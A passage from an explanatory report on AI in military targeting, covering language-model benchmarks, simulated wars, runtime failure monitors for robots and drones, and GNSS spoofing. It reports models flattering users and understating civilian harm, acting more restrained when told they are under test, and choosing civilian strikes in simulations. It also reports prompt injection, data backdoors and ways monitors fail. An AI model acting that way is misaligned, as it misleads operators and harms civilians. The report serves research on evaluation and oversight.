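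Contradictions hurt performance more. When the team replaced 40% of the facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, the same model's score fell to 0.48. Models tended to pick one version and ignore the other. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because nobody can choose a target that the text no longer mentions. No human officers took the test for comparison. The models' behaviour is more worrying than their scores, because an officer who reads a confident plan can't tell that half the evidence for it was missing.

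A model can also give wrong information by accurately reporting an outdated record. Suppose a file lists a building as a barracks, but the army left four years ago and a clinic moved in. A model that reads the file writes that the building is a barracks. If a second report copied the file, a model combining the two may treat them as independent confirmation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that outdated data can feed directly into decisions to use force, and benvanroo suspects that it led to the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran.

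### Answers that shift with the question

A model may also give the answer its user seems to want. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences can reward agreement. An officer who writes "confirm that this warehouse is a valid target" may get a more one-sided answer than an officer who asks what the warehouse is for. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that understates expected civilian harm because an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Researchers have seen this kind of failure in experiments, but how often it happens in actual targeting work is unknown.

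Small changes in wording can alter a language model's answer even when the facts stay the same. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios covered every combination of high and low chances of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and cost. Each model rated each combination ten times, then ten more times with an added sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values. The added sentence lowered every model's average rating, and the overall average fell from 20.7 to 7.3.

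The extra sentence also changed which facts most affected the models' answers. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 with it. This was mainly because success and public support lost influence, and there is only weak evidence that civilian deaths gained any. Starting a war is a different decision from choosing a target, but the result is a problem for testing, because a model can look restrained in an obvious safety test and answer differently in actual use.

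Randomness in picking tokens and a company's content filters can each produce different answers to identically worded prompts. Li and colleagues found that the three closed commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in the former Soviet region, even though the violence was comparable.

An enemy can plant instructions in a message or web page that they expect an opponent's model to process. The model may follow them because it receives its own instructions and the documents it has to analyse as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. A human analyst would probably find such a passage odd. An enemy can also tamper with the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Khlaaf cited an admission by Anthropic that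 about 250 documents are enough to change a model's behaviour.

### Ten options in eight seconds

The US Air Force has compared software with people directly, in two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The second, held near Las Vegas in summer 2025, was about matching an aircraft and a weapon to a target. Six companies and one in-house team watched battle-management crews at work and wrote software to help them. Crews with the software then competed against crews without it.

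The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes an experiment run by the team of Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force. Claude said the software generated ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while the human crew took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the ten weren't usable. One, he said, relied on a weapon with an infrared sensor and didn't account for the cloudy sky. Two weeks had left too little time to build in checks, and later versions should account for such conditions, but Claude still expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future.

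The cloud mistake is an omission that is fairly easy to fix, because a program can compare a weapon's limits with the weather forecast. Checking the options also takes time, and if staff spend more than about 95 seconds on each of the ten, the whole process takes longer than the crew needed to write its three. The general didn't say how many options were unusable, and The War Zone doesn't identify which of the tools, if any, used a language model. DASH is good evidence that software can propose plans quickly, but it doesn't provide an error rate for language models.

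### Simulated wars

Early war games with language models mostly measured escalation. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play nations in a crisis and scored how far they escalated it. Those models are several generations old. Drinkall adapted the study's code to test which targets models would strike.

In each of Drinkall's simulations, a single model played six nations for 14 turns, and each nation could take three actions a turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the 30 were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Each model played 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions.

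| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

In each simulation, six nations could take up to three actions per turn for 14 turns, or 252 actions in total, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. That is still far too often for an army, because deliberately attacking a hospital full of patients is a war crime even if every other strike is lawful. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, depending on the military advantage and the expected harm. Strikes also became more harmful as the simulations went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty estimate based on past attacks, and the average estimate rose from 16.5 in the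 first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

The options had plain labels, so the models that chose to strike a hospital had not mistaken it for a barracks. The test therefore measures how readily a model recommends an unlawful strike, not how often it misreads evidence. Drinkall acknowledges that having strikes make up half the options may have encouraged aggression, and that there was no human baseline. The results also vary a lot from run to run. GPT-4o struck civilian targets in some simulations and none in others, with the same rules and starting crisis.

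GPT-4o answers questions about the law of war rather well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and GPT-4o tied for first place with 95.4%. But a multiple-choice question makes it clear that a rule is at stake and includes the right answer among the options, whereas in a simulated war the model has to recognize without prompting that the rule applies.

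*WARBENCH* supports the same conclusion. Its scenarios included dilemmas such as human shields and military targets beside protected sites, and the models that most often identified the relevant legal limits also complied with them most often. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92.0% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Reasoning before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. These models are better than the ones Drinkall tested, but the two tests differ too much for the difference in their results to measure progress. The three models that graded the answers were also being tested, although they had to follow checklists written by military lawyers.

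### Current models at staff work

The best test of recent models is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which gave 20 of them the first task in US military planning. In this task, called mission analysis, a staff reads everything available and defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Military planners wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs. Another language model graded the briefs.

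The top model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate was 58% for points stated in a single document, 49% for points a model had to assemble from several documents, and 33% for judgements it had to infer. Models were especially bad at identifying what the commander still needed to know. More reasoning effort made no consistent difference.

At least 60% of the missed requirements were points that a brief left out, while 1.6% were incorrect or unsupported statements. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments and the brief called them "willing regional partners". A reader would find nothing wrong with that phrase, but a planner who needs permission to fly over one of those countries can't use it.

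The 1.6% is not a hallucination rate, because the grading model never saw the source documents and would have missed any invented detail that no requirement covered. The planners had also listed specific mistakes to look for, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. In the section on known facts, models made these mistakes in 44% of the cases where they could have. That figure may be too high, because in a sample of 42 of these verdicts, the grading model found the mistake in about 45%, while a majority of human planners found it in about 17%. Confusing wording contributed to the disagreement, and the team corrected it before the main test.

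A content filter cut off all of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs on one crisis and four of the five on another. The briefs stopped mid-sentence with no message about a refusal, so an officer who received one might not realise that the rest was missing.

Scale AI, which employs most of the *MA-Bench* team, also sells planning software to the Pentagon. The low scores do little to promote such software, and the team published the documents, briefs and verdicts for others to check.

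### Where the 50% figure comes from

Khlaaf thinks language models should have no role in targeting. The figure most often cited for this argument is an accuracy of about 50%. It appears in Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett's *Key Questions on the Role of Technology in the Expanding Middle East* (2026), a collection of expert comments published on 5 March, where Khlaaf wrote that generative AI fabricates outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". Khlaaf did not name a model, task or test in the comment.

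Two weeks later, on PBS, Khlaaf gave similar accuracy figures for Maven, citing a two-year-old investigation that put it at 50% on average and as low as 30% in some situations. By August the range was 30 to 60%. The investigation, from early 2024, can't have measured Claude on Maven, because Drinkall dates Claude's arrival on Palantir's classified systems to November 2024. It very probably measured how often Maven's vision models recognised objects in images. The figures are a reason to worry about Maven, but they don't measure how often language models make errors in targeting.

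A program guessing among 20 equally common types of vehicle would be right 5% of the time. An accuracy of 50% is therefore not necessarily close to flipping a coin, though Khlaaf suggested on PBS that it is.

The argument doesn't depend on that number. Khlaaf's better point is that models do worst in situations unlike their training data, which war keeps producing. On PBS she mentioned an Air Force targeting model that its developers believed was 90% accurate but was 25% accurate in practice. She also argues on the AI Now Institute's website that a person can't sift through the thousands of data points behind an answer to see whether it is wrong. And if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, Khlaaf sees no reason to trust them for advice that hurried reviewers tend to accept. Whether that follows depends on how many errors reviewers catch and on the task, since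 a summary with links to its sources is much easier to check than a ranking of 300 targets.

Supporters of these tools emphasize speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, says AI tools can turn work that took hours or days into seconds, while people still decide what to shoot. Supporters can also point to rapid progress. In *MA-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 higher than GPT-5.4 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. They also argue that the alternative to a flawed model is a tired human staff. People miss things too, and a planning team needs a week or more to write one of these briefs. The planners who graded the model briefs agreed with each other only moderately (a score of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

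This is a fair objection to treating 62% as a failing grade, but it isn't evidence that the models do better than a tired staff. Nobody has published a tired staff's score on the same task. Since supporters want the models used, it is reasonable to expect them to produce that score.

The case for language models is weaker inside weapons. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that they would add anything there yet. A weapon without a data link would have to carry a small model. In *WARBENCH*, the three small models that Li and colleagues tested on a gaming laptop complied with the law in only 31% to 38.5% of cases and took about half a minute per decision. Compressing them to run faster cut compliance to between 7.5% and 14.5%. A purpose-built military model might do better, but it would also have to outperform the image classifier it replaced.

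### A test that would decide between them

The missing experiment would give the same documents to a rested staff, a staff at the end of a long shift, a tired staff with a language model, and the model alone. The documents would include traps with known answers, such as a building that has changed use, a report copied from another, and an ambiguous word in translation. Experts would judge the results without knowing who or what produced them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues want to anchor their scale with human-written briefs and with ratings from experts who have the source documents at hand. The prompts shouldn't mention a test, given what Chupilkin found.

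The trial should count civilian sites proposed as targets separately from lawful targets missed, and should include checking in the time measured. If tired staff made fewer serious mistakes with the model than without it, Khlaaf's objection would fail for that job. The supporters' case would fail if staff proposed more civilian sites with the model, however much faster they worked. The Air Force already has the crews, software and building to run such a trial.

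## How can errors be detected while a model is running?

A runtime monitor is a separate check meant to detect, while a model is working, whether the route or summary now on the operator's screen is wrong. A trial before deployment can't do this, because it only estimates how often the model fails. The monitor usually combines a score, which should rise when the model is going wrong, with a threshold above which it raises an alarm.

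Researchers have tested most of these monitors on robot arms, because an arm can fail hundreds of times without hurting anyone and it is easy to see whether it has completed a task such as folding a towel. Many of the arms run on diffusion models that plan a short sequence of movements. The arm carries out the first few, and then the model plans again. A drone would use a diffusion planner in much the same way.

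### Watching a sample settle

At each denoising step, a diffusion model's noise estimate implies a prediction of the finished sample, x̂₀. Aithal and colleagues noticed that for valid samples this prediction stops changing near the end. For samples that result from mode interpolation, it keeps moving. Their score is the variance of the prediction over a window of steps from T₁ to T₂:

Hal = (1 / |T₂ − T₁|) · Σ (x̂₀ at step t − average x̂₀ over the window)²

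In the earlier example, an obstacle has safe routes 2 m to either side. With the smoothed score function, a route that ends 20 cm right of centre, inside the obstacle, has predicted end positions of about 1, 5 and 20 cm in its last three steps. Their variance is about 0.007 m². A route that ends near 2 m moves by less than a millimetre over the same steps, so its variance is tens of thousands of times smaller. Because the variance measures movement and not position, a route balanced exactly on the centre line would have no variance and would pass, although sampling noise makes that unlikely.

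On synthetic data, a threshold on this score removed over 95% of hallucinations and kept 96% of valid samples. On generated images of hands, it removed 80% of the bad images and kept 81% of the good ones. The labelled set had 88 good hands and 40 bad ones, so the filter would remove 32 bad hands and 17 good ones, and about one in ten of the remaining images would still be bad.

The method needs access to the model's intermediate steps, and someone has to choose which window of steps to use. Aithal and colleagues used the last 15 steps for points on a line, but steps 850 to 700 of a 1,000-step countdown for pictures of shapes, because those pictures settled much earlier. When Sobieski and colleagues retested the filter on hands, they picked the window that worked best on their labelled images, which nobody could do for an unfamiliar scene during a mission. They also tried restarting the model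 32 times from slightly altered noise and measuring how far apart the finished samples were. This separated good hands from bad ones slightly better, but required 32 extra runs per image. Both filters did better on some datasets than on others.

Similar signals work for world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) found that hallucinations are more likely when the prediction shifts between denoising steps, and when runs that start from different random noise produce different predictions. Neither signal needs labelled examples or extra training.

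The variance check can also examine another model's output, but this requires running an additional diffusion process. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that this takes a lot of computation and that variance alone missed false relations between variables. For example, a speed and an engine reading might each look normal but be impossible together. Variance also does little to reveal errors caused by bad information. If the camera can't see a pane of glass, the planner may settle on a route through it without any instability.

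### Comparing each plan with the next

A planner that switches between left and right as it nears an obstacle gives a warning that doesn't depend on its inner workings. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel around this idea. The program draws a batch of plans, lets the robot carry out the first few movements, and draws another batch. The two batches cover some of the same future moments, so the program can measure the statistical distance D between them there. It adds up the distances over the run:

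ηₜ = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ

An alarm goes off when the summed distance between batches passes a threshold. Batches are compared instead of single routes because a planner with two good options may produce a left-hand route once and a right-hand route the next time. If both batches are half left and half right, the distance between them stays small.

A robot that consistently does the wrong thing passes this check, so Sentinel also sends a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task and the elapsed time. The model classifies the run as fine or failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond.

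In simulations of two robots closing a box, comparing plans caught 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successful runs. Some boxes were of unfamiliar sizes, and baselines that measured only how unusual the camera image looked flagged every successful run with those boxes. In tests where most failures were steady, comparing plans caught 44%. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate. In ten successful and ten failed runs of a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm. Comparing plans alone caught eight failures, and the vision-language model alone caught nine.

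Agia (2026) adds in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that some failures may be neither erratic nor steady, and that Sentinel detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them.

### Where to set the alarm

Sentinel sets its threshold by conformal calibration, which uses past runs to put a proven upper limit on the false-alarm rate. For example, an army with data from 99 successful flights could record the highest score the monitor reached on each flight and set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these scores. The highest score from a new successful flight of the same kind is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. The flight raises a false alarm only if its score is among the top five, so the probability is at most 5%.

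In general, for n runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, with scores ranked from lowest to highest. Agia and colleagues had ten runs for the chair. A 5% limit would require an 11th score, so the lowest limit ten runs can support is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs.

The 5% is also an average over the possible sets of 99 flights. A single set could easily give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 3% or 7%. The limit applies to whatever unit the army calibrated on. If that was a one-minute segment, a flight of 20 segments with independent errors would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

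None of this limits how many failures the monitor misses. If the score were a random number unrelated to the flight, calibration would still hold false alarms to 5%, but the monitor would catch only about 5% of crashes. Agia points out that a guarantee on detection would also require data from failed runs.

The proof also assumes that the new flight resembles the old ones, and an enemy has good reason to make it different. Smoke, jamming or new camouflage can raise the scores of good flights so much that the alarm sounds constantly. An enemy can also cause a failure that looks ordinary, for instance by spoofing satellite navigation (GNSS) with plausible coordinates. The false-alarm limit would then still appear to hold while the drone flew to the wrong place.

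### Learning from successful runs

Failed robot runs are hard to collect, since there are countless ways to fail and some destroy the robot. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. Its best-performing score comes from a flow model, a relative of diffusion models, trained to turn camera images and robot positions from those runs into bell-curve noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to end up farther from the centre of the bell curve than familiar ones, so the score is the squared distance from the centre. The threshold for flagging a failure changes over the course of a run, because some phases of a task normally score higher than others.

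The team, mostly at the Toyota Research Institute, tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms, and on real robots that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. A monitor that always raises an alarm would get 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures use the detection score that did best in each setting, so an operator who had to choose one beforehand would probably do worse.

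FAIL-Detect is much faster than Sentinel's method, which compares plans. In one task, FAIL-Detect took 0.04 seconds to compute its score, while Sentinel's method, which drew 256 plans each time, took 1.45 seconds. In the simulations, Sentinel's method usually raised its alarm after a successful robot would have finished.

The researchers also tested the real robots under changed conditions. They crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or swapped in a green towel the robot had never seen. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most monitors became far too sensitive, and some flagged almost every successful run. Recalibrating the thresholds on successful runs from the new conditions helped. To do the same for a new kind of jamming, an army would first need enough successful flights through it.

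A detector's accuracy on one model is also weak evidence of its accuracy on another. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) ran FAIL-Detect's flow score on two robot controllers doing the same simulated tasks. The score's balanced accuracy was 86% on one controller and 53% on the other, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Waiting for two warning signs

Unusual input alone is a poor warning of failure because a good model can often handle it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which is meant to distinguish unusual input the model can handle from input that will make it fail. FIPER raises an alarm only if both the input is unfamiliar and the planned actions are uncertain.

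To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER trains one neural network to copy the outputs of another, randomly set network on successful runs. The copy is accurate on familiar inputs and less accurate on unfamiliar ones. To measure uncertainty, FIPER draws a batch of plans, sorts the planned positions for each future moment into bins, and calculates their entropy, which is high when the positions are scattered. Two tight clusters to the left and right of an obstacle have low entropy even though they are far apart. Methods that compare successive plans can raise a false alarm when a robot commits to one side, which the entropy score is meant to avoid. FIPER sums each score over a short recent period so that a single unusual image doesn't trigger an alarm.

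The tests covered three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). FIPER's average balanced accuracy was 78%. Its four competitors, which included Sentinel's plan comparison and FAIL-Detect's flow score, scored between 61% and 69%. When FIPER detected a failure, the alarm came on average 30% of the way through the time allowed.

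| FIPER setting | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% |
| Both signs, conformal band | 72% | 16% |
| Either sign, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% |

The sensitive threshold gave the best overall result, but the proven limit on false alarms applies to the conformal band instead. The band's permitted false-alarm rate ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged 5.5%, but the measured rate was 16%. A likely reason is that the tests included successful runs under altered conditions, which the proof doesn't cover. The team also used the same runs for training and calibration, which strictly speaking breaks the proof's assumptions.

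Training a monitor on failed runs as well as successful ones can lead to earlier warnings. Liu and colleagues trained a monitor on both and had it predict how the scene would look after a proposed action. On the controller on which the flow score failed, its balanced accuracy was 77%, compared with 81% for FIPER. But on average it raised an alarm 33% of the way through a run, while FIPER did so at 81%, counting a missed failure as 100%.

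### A clock that beats the monitors

Some of the reported accuracy may come from how long runs last rather than from recognising failure. In many robot tests, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues until time runs out. An alarm that goes off at a fixed late moment will then catch nearly all the failures with few false alarms, because most successful runs have already ended.

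In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) calibrated such a clock, which has no sensors, in the same way as the real monitors. On the T-shaped object, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 71% for FIPER, and it matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. To confirm the cause, the team ran a robot controller through 816 new simulated episodes and scored the clock with and without stopping each episode at success. Stopping raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% to 96.5%.

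Detection was less accurate among runs still going a quarter of the way through the time limit, when elapsed time can't help identify failures. For the T-shaped object, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 53% at that point, and Sentinel's plan comparison ranged from 49% to 63% across ten versions of the task. FIPER does better on a measure that gives more credit for early alarms. On that measure, using elapsed time alone was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on two tasks, so FIPER is detecting something besides time. Römer and colleagues had also suspected that scores summed over a whole run mostly detect its length, so they used a short period instead.

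Failed drone flights, by contrast, are often shorter than successful ones because a collision ends the flight early. A monitor that is accurate only because it waits would therefore be useless on a drone.

### Unfamiliar input and failure

A monitor that measures only how unfamiliar a scene is can raise false alarms and miss real errors. It will flag a planner trained over green fields when it flies over snow, even if the planner flies well there. It will also miss the error when a planner blends two good routes into a collision on a street like those in its training data.

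*PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks only whether something is in a robot arm's way. The monitor projects the arm's next movements onto the camera image to mark out a corridor. It predicts how each patch of the image should look during normal work, ignores changes that the arm itself causes, and raises an alarm if an unexplained change stays inside the corridor. The team compared it with other monitors on 400 short recordings of two robot arms, one folding a towel and the other putting a cup on a rack. The monitors were supposed to raise an alarm only for a lasting obstruction in the corridor.

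| Monitor | False alarms, undisturbed | False alarms, clutter outside the corridor | False alarms, brief obstruction | Lasting obstructions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual image | 1% | 78% | 90% | 99% |
| Uncertain action | 2% | 8% | 20% | 32% |
| FIPER-style | 3% | 26% | 39% | 86% |
| PATCH | 5% | 4% | 7% | 97% |

PATCH's balanced accuracy was 96%, against 82% for the FIPER-style monitor. The team then tested three monitors on live robots, with 20 trials per monitor. The robots paused after an alarm and resumed once the path was clear. They finished the task in 17 trials with PATCH, six with the FIPER-style monitor and three with a vision-language model. The FIPER-style monitor often failed to recognise that the obstruction had gone. The vision-language model took 2.85 seconds to answer, by which time the arm could already have hit something.

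The comparison somewhat favours PATCH because the researchers designed the test around PATCH's purpose, whereas FIPER is meant to predict robot failures of any kind. A robot arm with a poor grip in an empty corridor might not trigger PATCH. PATCH also requires fixed, carefully calibrated cameras, so a drone with a moving camera couldn't use it without further work.

### Checking what a language model writes

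A summary of intelligence has no corridor and no next movement, but an operator can ask for it again. To check agreement, a program puts the same question to the language model several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely they spread. One measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose staff ask the model ten times how many trucks left a depot. Five of the answers are 12, three are 9, and two are that the report gives no number. H is then 1.03, which is a good reason to check the report. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. The check works because an invented number has no basis in the documents, so it tends to vary from one answer to the next.

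Comparing a model's repeated answers fails to catch a mistake the model makes every time. If it always translates a particular Arabic word for "payment" as "payload", its answers will agree perfectly. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) studies language models that write by diffusion, and separates "flickering" hallucinations from "ghost" ones that are harder to detect. Ghosts remained harder to detect even with a method that looked only at how the model settled on its words during a single run. That method scored between 0.60 and 0.79 on ghosts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

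Comparing the text with the source record can catch some of these consistent errors. A program or a second language model splits the draft into separate claims, looks for the passage behind each one, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or missing from the record. This check would catch an invented truck. It would catch the "payload" error only if the checker used the original Arabic and translated it correctly, because the summary matches the faulty translation. A second model with similar training may make the same mistake.

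A claim copied from an outdated file, such as the one that lists a clinic as a barracks, also passes because it matches its source. Omissions accounted for most of the missed requirements in *MA-Bench*. To find them, a program has to start with the record and check whether the draft includes what is there, because checking the draft's claims doesn't show what the draft left out.

### Why most alarms can be false

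Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 1 segment in 200 contains a failure, and the monitor catches 95% of failures and flags 5% of good segments. Of 10,000 segments, 50 contain failures and 9,950 are good. The monitor raises about 48 true alarms and 498 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are real. It also misses two or three failures.

The same calculation with measured rates illustrates the problem, but the rates come from short laboratory runs, so the table isn't a forecast for any military system.

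| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, sensitive threshold | 46 | 3,483 | 1.3% |
| FIPER, conformal band | 36 | 1,592 | 2.2% |
| Sentinel, chair test | 50 | 995 | 4.8% |
| PATCH | 49 | 498 | 8.9% |

If 95% of failures are detected, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for half the alarms to be real. Conformal calibration needs at least 199 successful runs to support a limit that low, and raising the alarm threshold to meet it would probably mean missing more failures.

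Another option is to run a second check on each alarm. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 45 true alarms and 25 false ones would remain, so 64% would be real. Missed failures would double to about five. Independence is hard to achieve, because glare that confuses one camera-based monitor is likely to confuse another. A radar or a second map would be a better second check than another score from the same image.

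How much a 9% share matters depends on what happens after each alarm. If a program just recalculates a route, 498 false alarms may be a minor nuisance, but if an analyst has to check each one, people may stop taking the alarms seriously.

### From robot arms to military vehicles

The arithmetic of calibration and base rates applies to any machine, but the measured accuracy figures don't carry over, partly because of vehicle speed. At 15 metres per second, a drone travels 210 m in the 14 seconds that GPT-4o took, about 22 m while a program compares 256 plans, and 60 cm while FAIL-Detect computes its score. The last two distances are based on times from a workstation graphics card, which a small drone can't carry.

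Comparing successive plans looks like the easiest method to transfer. The drone planner that Valuev and colleagues tested replans so often that consecutive plans overlap almost completely. But a drone following the wrong map or a false GNSS position can still produce consistent plans, so detecting these errors requires an independent estimate of its position.

The closest evidence from moving robots is *InFeR* (2025), which adds failure detection and recovery to two models that navigate by camera. In real-world tests, it detected and handled several types of failure, including unreachable goals, at high rates. These results are encouraging for ordinary navigation, but jamming and decoys are a harder problem because an adversary can adapt to the monitor.

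Calibration is also harder for targeting than for a robot arm, because it needs runs known to be successful. After a strike, it may take months to learn who was in the building, if anyone ever does. Suppose five of the 99 "successes" in the calibration set were really undetected mistakes, and they had the five highest scores. The 95th smallest score, which sets the alarm threshold, would then belong to one of the mistakes.

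## How does a navigation error become a targeting error, and what should happen when one is found?

A monitor that checks whether a drone's plan looks sensible can't detect a sensible route planned from the wrong starting position. If the drone then reports a target, people or weapons may act on coordinates that are hundreds of metres off, even though the image classifier recognised the object correctly.

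### Three ways to find a position

A GNSS receiver times radio signals from several satellites, converts the times into distances, and solves for its own position and the error in its clock. The signals are very weak when they arrive, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Jamming is easier to notice because the receiver stops giving a position. A spoofed receiver keeps giving one, and it can look as precise as a real one.

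Inertial sensors need no outside signal. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure turns, and a computer adds up the motion from a known starting point. It also adds up the errors. A constant acceleration error a produces, after t seconds, a position error of

½ · a · t²

A constant acceleration error of 0.001 m/s², about a ten-thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by 1.8 m after one minute, 45 m after five and 180 m after ten. A sensor tilt of 0.006 degrees is enough to cause this, because the sensor then registers a little of gravity as sideways acceleration. A camera that tracks the ground moving past can slow the drift, but according to *SASGeo* (2026), the error still grows until the drone gets an absolute position.

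Matching the camera's view to a stored map of satellite or aerial images can supply a position fix. The same place can look very different in another season, in different light or from another height, so *SASGeo* proposes matching roads, rivers, railways and building outlines, which tend to outlast colours and textures. It also proposes withholding the position if the evidence is poor. So far the project has tested its matching method on synthetic data, not in flight. Withholding a doubtful position also has a drawback, because the inertial error keeps growing in the meantime.

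### From the wrong position to the wrong target

A drone that spots a vehicle works out the vehicle's coordinates from its own:

target position = drone position + distance × direction

If the drone's estimated position is 180 m too far east, so is every target position it reports. An error in direction adds to this. One degree of error shifts the reported position of a target 3 km away by 52 m.

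The consequences depend on who or what uses the wrong coordinates. A drone that steers by keeping the target in its camera view can still hit the right vehicle, because it only needs to know where the vehicle is relative to itself. A second weapon guided by the reported coordinates will hit whatever is at that location. The coordinates can mislead a person or program that uses them to look up a building in a database or search for it with another camera.

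A location error misled an aircrew in this way in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, with no AI or jamming involved. An American AC-130 gunship was supporting Afghan troops against a Taliban-held compound and instead destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), about 400 m away. In the official account, *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015), General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, said the ground team sent the correct coordinates for the compound. But the crew had moved about eight miles away to avoid a suspected missile. At that distance the aircraft's sensors were less accurate, and the fire-control system placed the coordinates in an open field more than 300 m from the compound. The crew looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description and found the hospital.

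When the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, its location system pointed to the right compound. By then the crew was relying on the physical description instead of the grid. According to the investigation report quoted in Air Force Times' *Pilots, crew of AC-130 gunship acknowledged confusion before striking Kunduz hospital* (2016), a sensor operator told the others that the grid put the sensor on a different compound, but the crew kept targeting the hospital. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* notes that the investigation found at least 30 deaths and that MSF later reported 42.

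The wrong identification remained after the location error that caused it had ended. When a drone's position is corrected, software should therefore also withdraw, or at least mark as unverified, every target the drone located while its position was wrong.

### Leaving the permitted area

A geofence is a boundary that a vehicle's software must not let it cross. The software checks the vehicle's estimated position against the boundary, so a drone whose estimate is wrong can cross a border while reporting that it is well inside its area.

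Ukrainian drones aimed at Russia entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days in 2026, and six fell in Estonia, according to figures from Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). On 7 May, two others hit an empty fuel depot 40 km inside Latvia. Nobody was hurt, but Latvia's defence minister resigned. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, calls his statement the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia uses this tactic.

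Ukraine has an obvious interest in that explanation, though it may well be right. Herem saw no reason to think Ukraine had deliberately routed drones through Estonia, but he listed mistakes in setting routes as a possible cause, along with electronic interference and damage from Russian air defences. There was still no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached Estonia through Lithuania and Latvia on 11 November. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace that night and NATO scrambled jets. None of these reports attributes the incursions to AI.

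A surviving flight log could help settle whether someone entered the wrong route or an enemy spoofed the drone. The GNSS and inertial positions should agree all the way to the crash if the route was wrong, but drift apart if the drone was spoofed.

### Checking whether the sources agree

A drone can make the same comparison during the flight. Integrity monitoring, a technique from aviation, checks whether independent measurements disagree by more than their normal errors would explain. It then calculates how large a position error could still go undetected.

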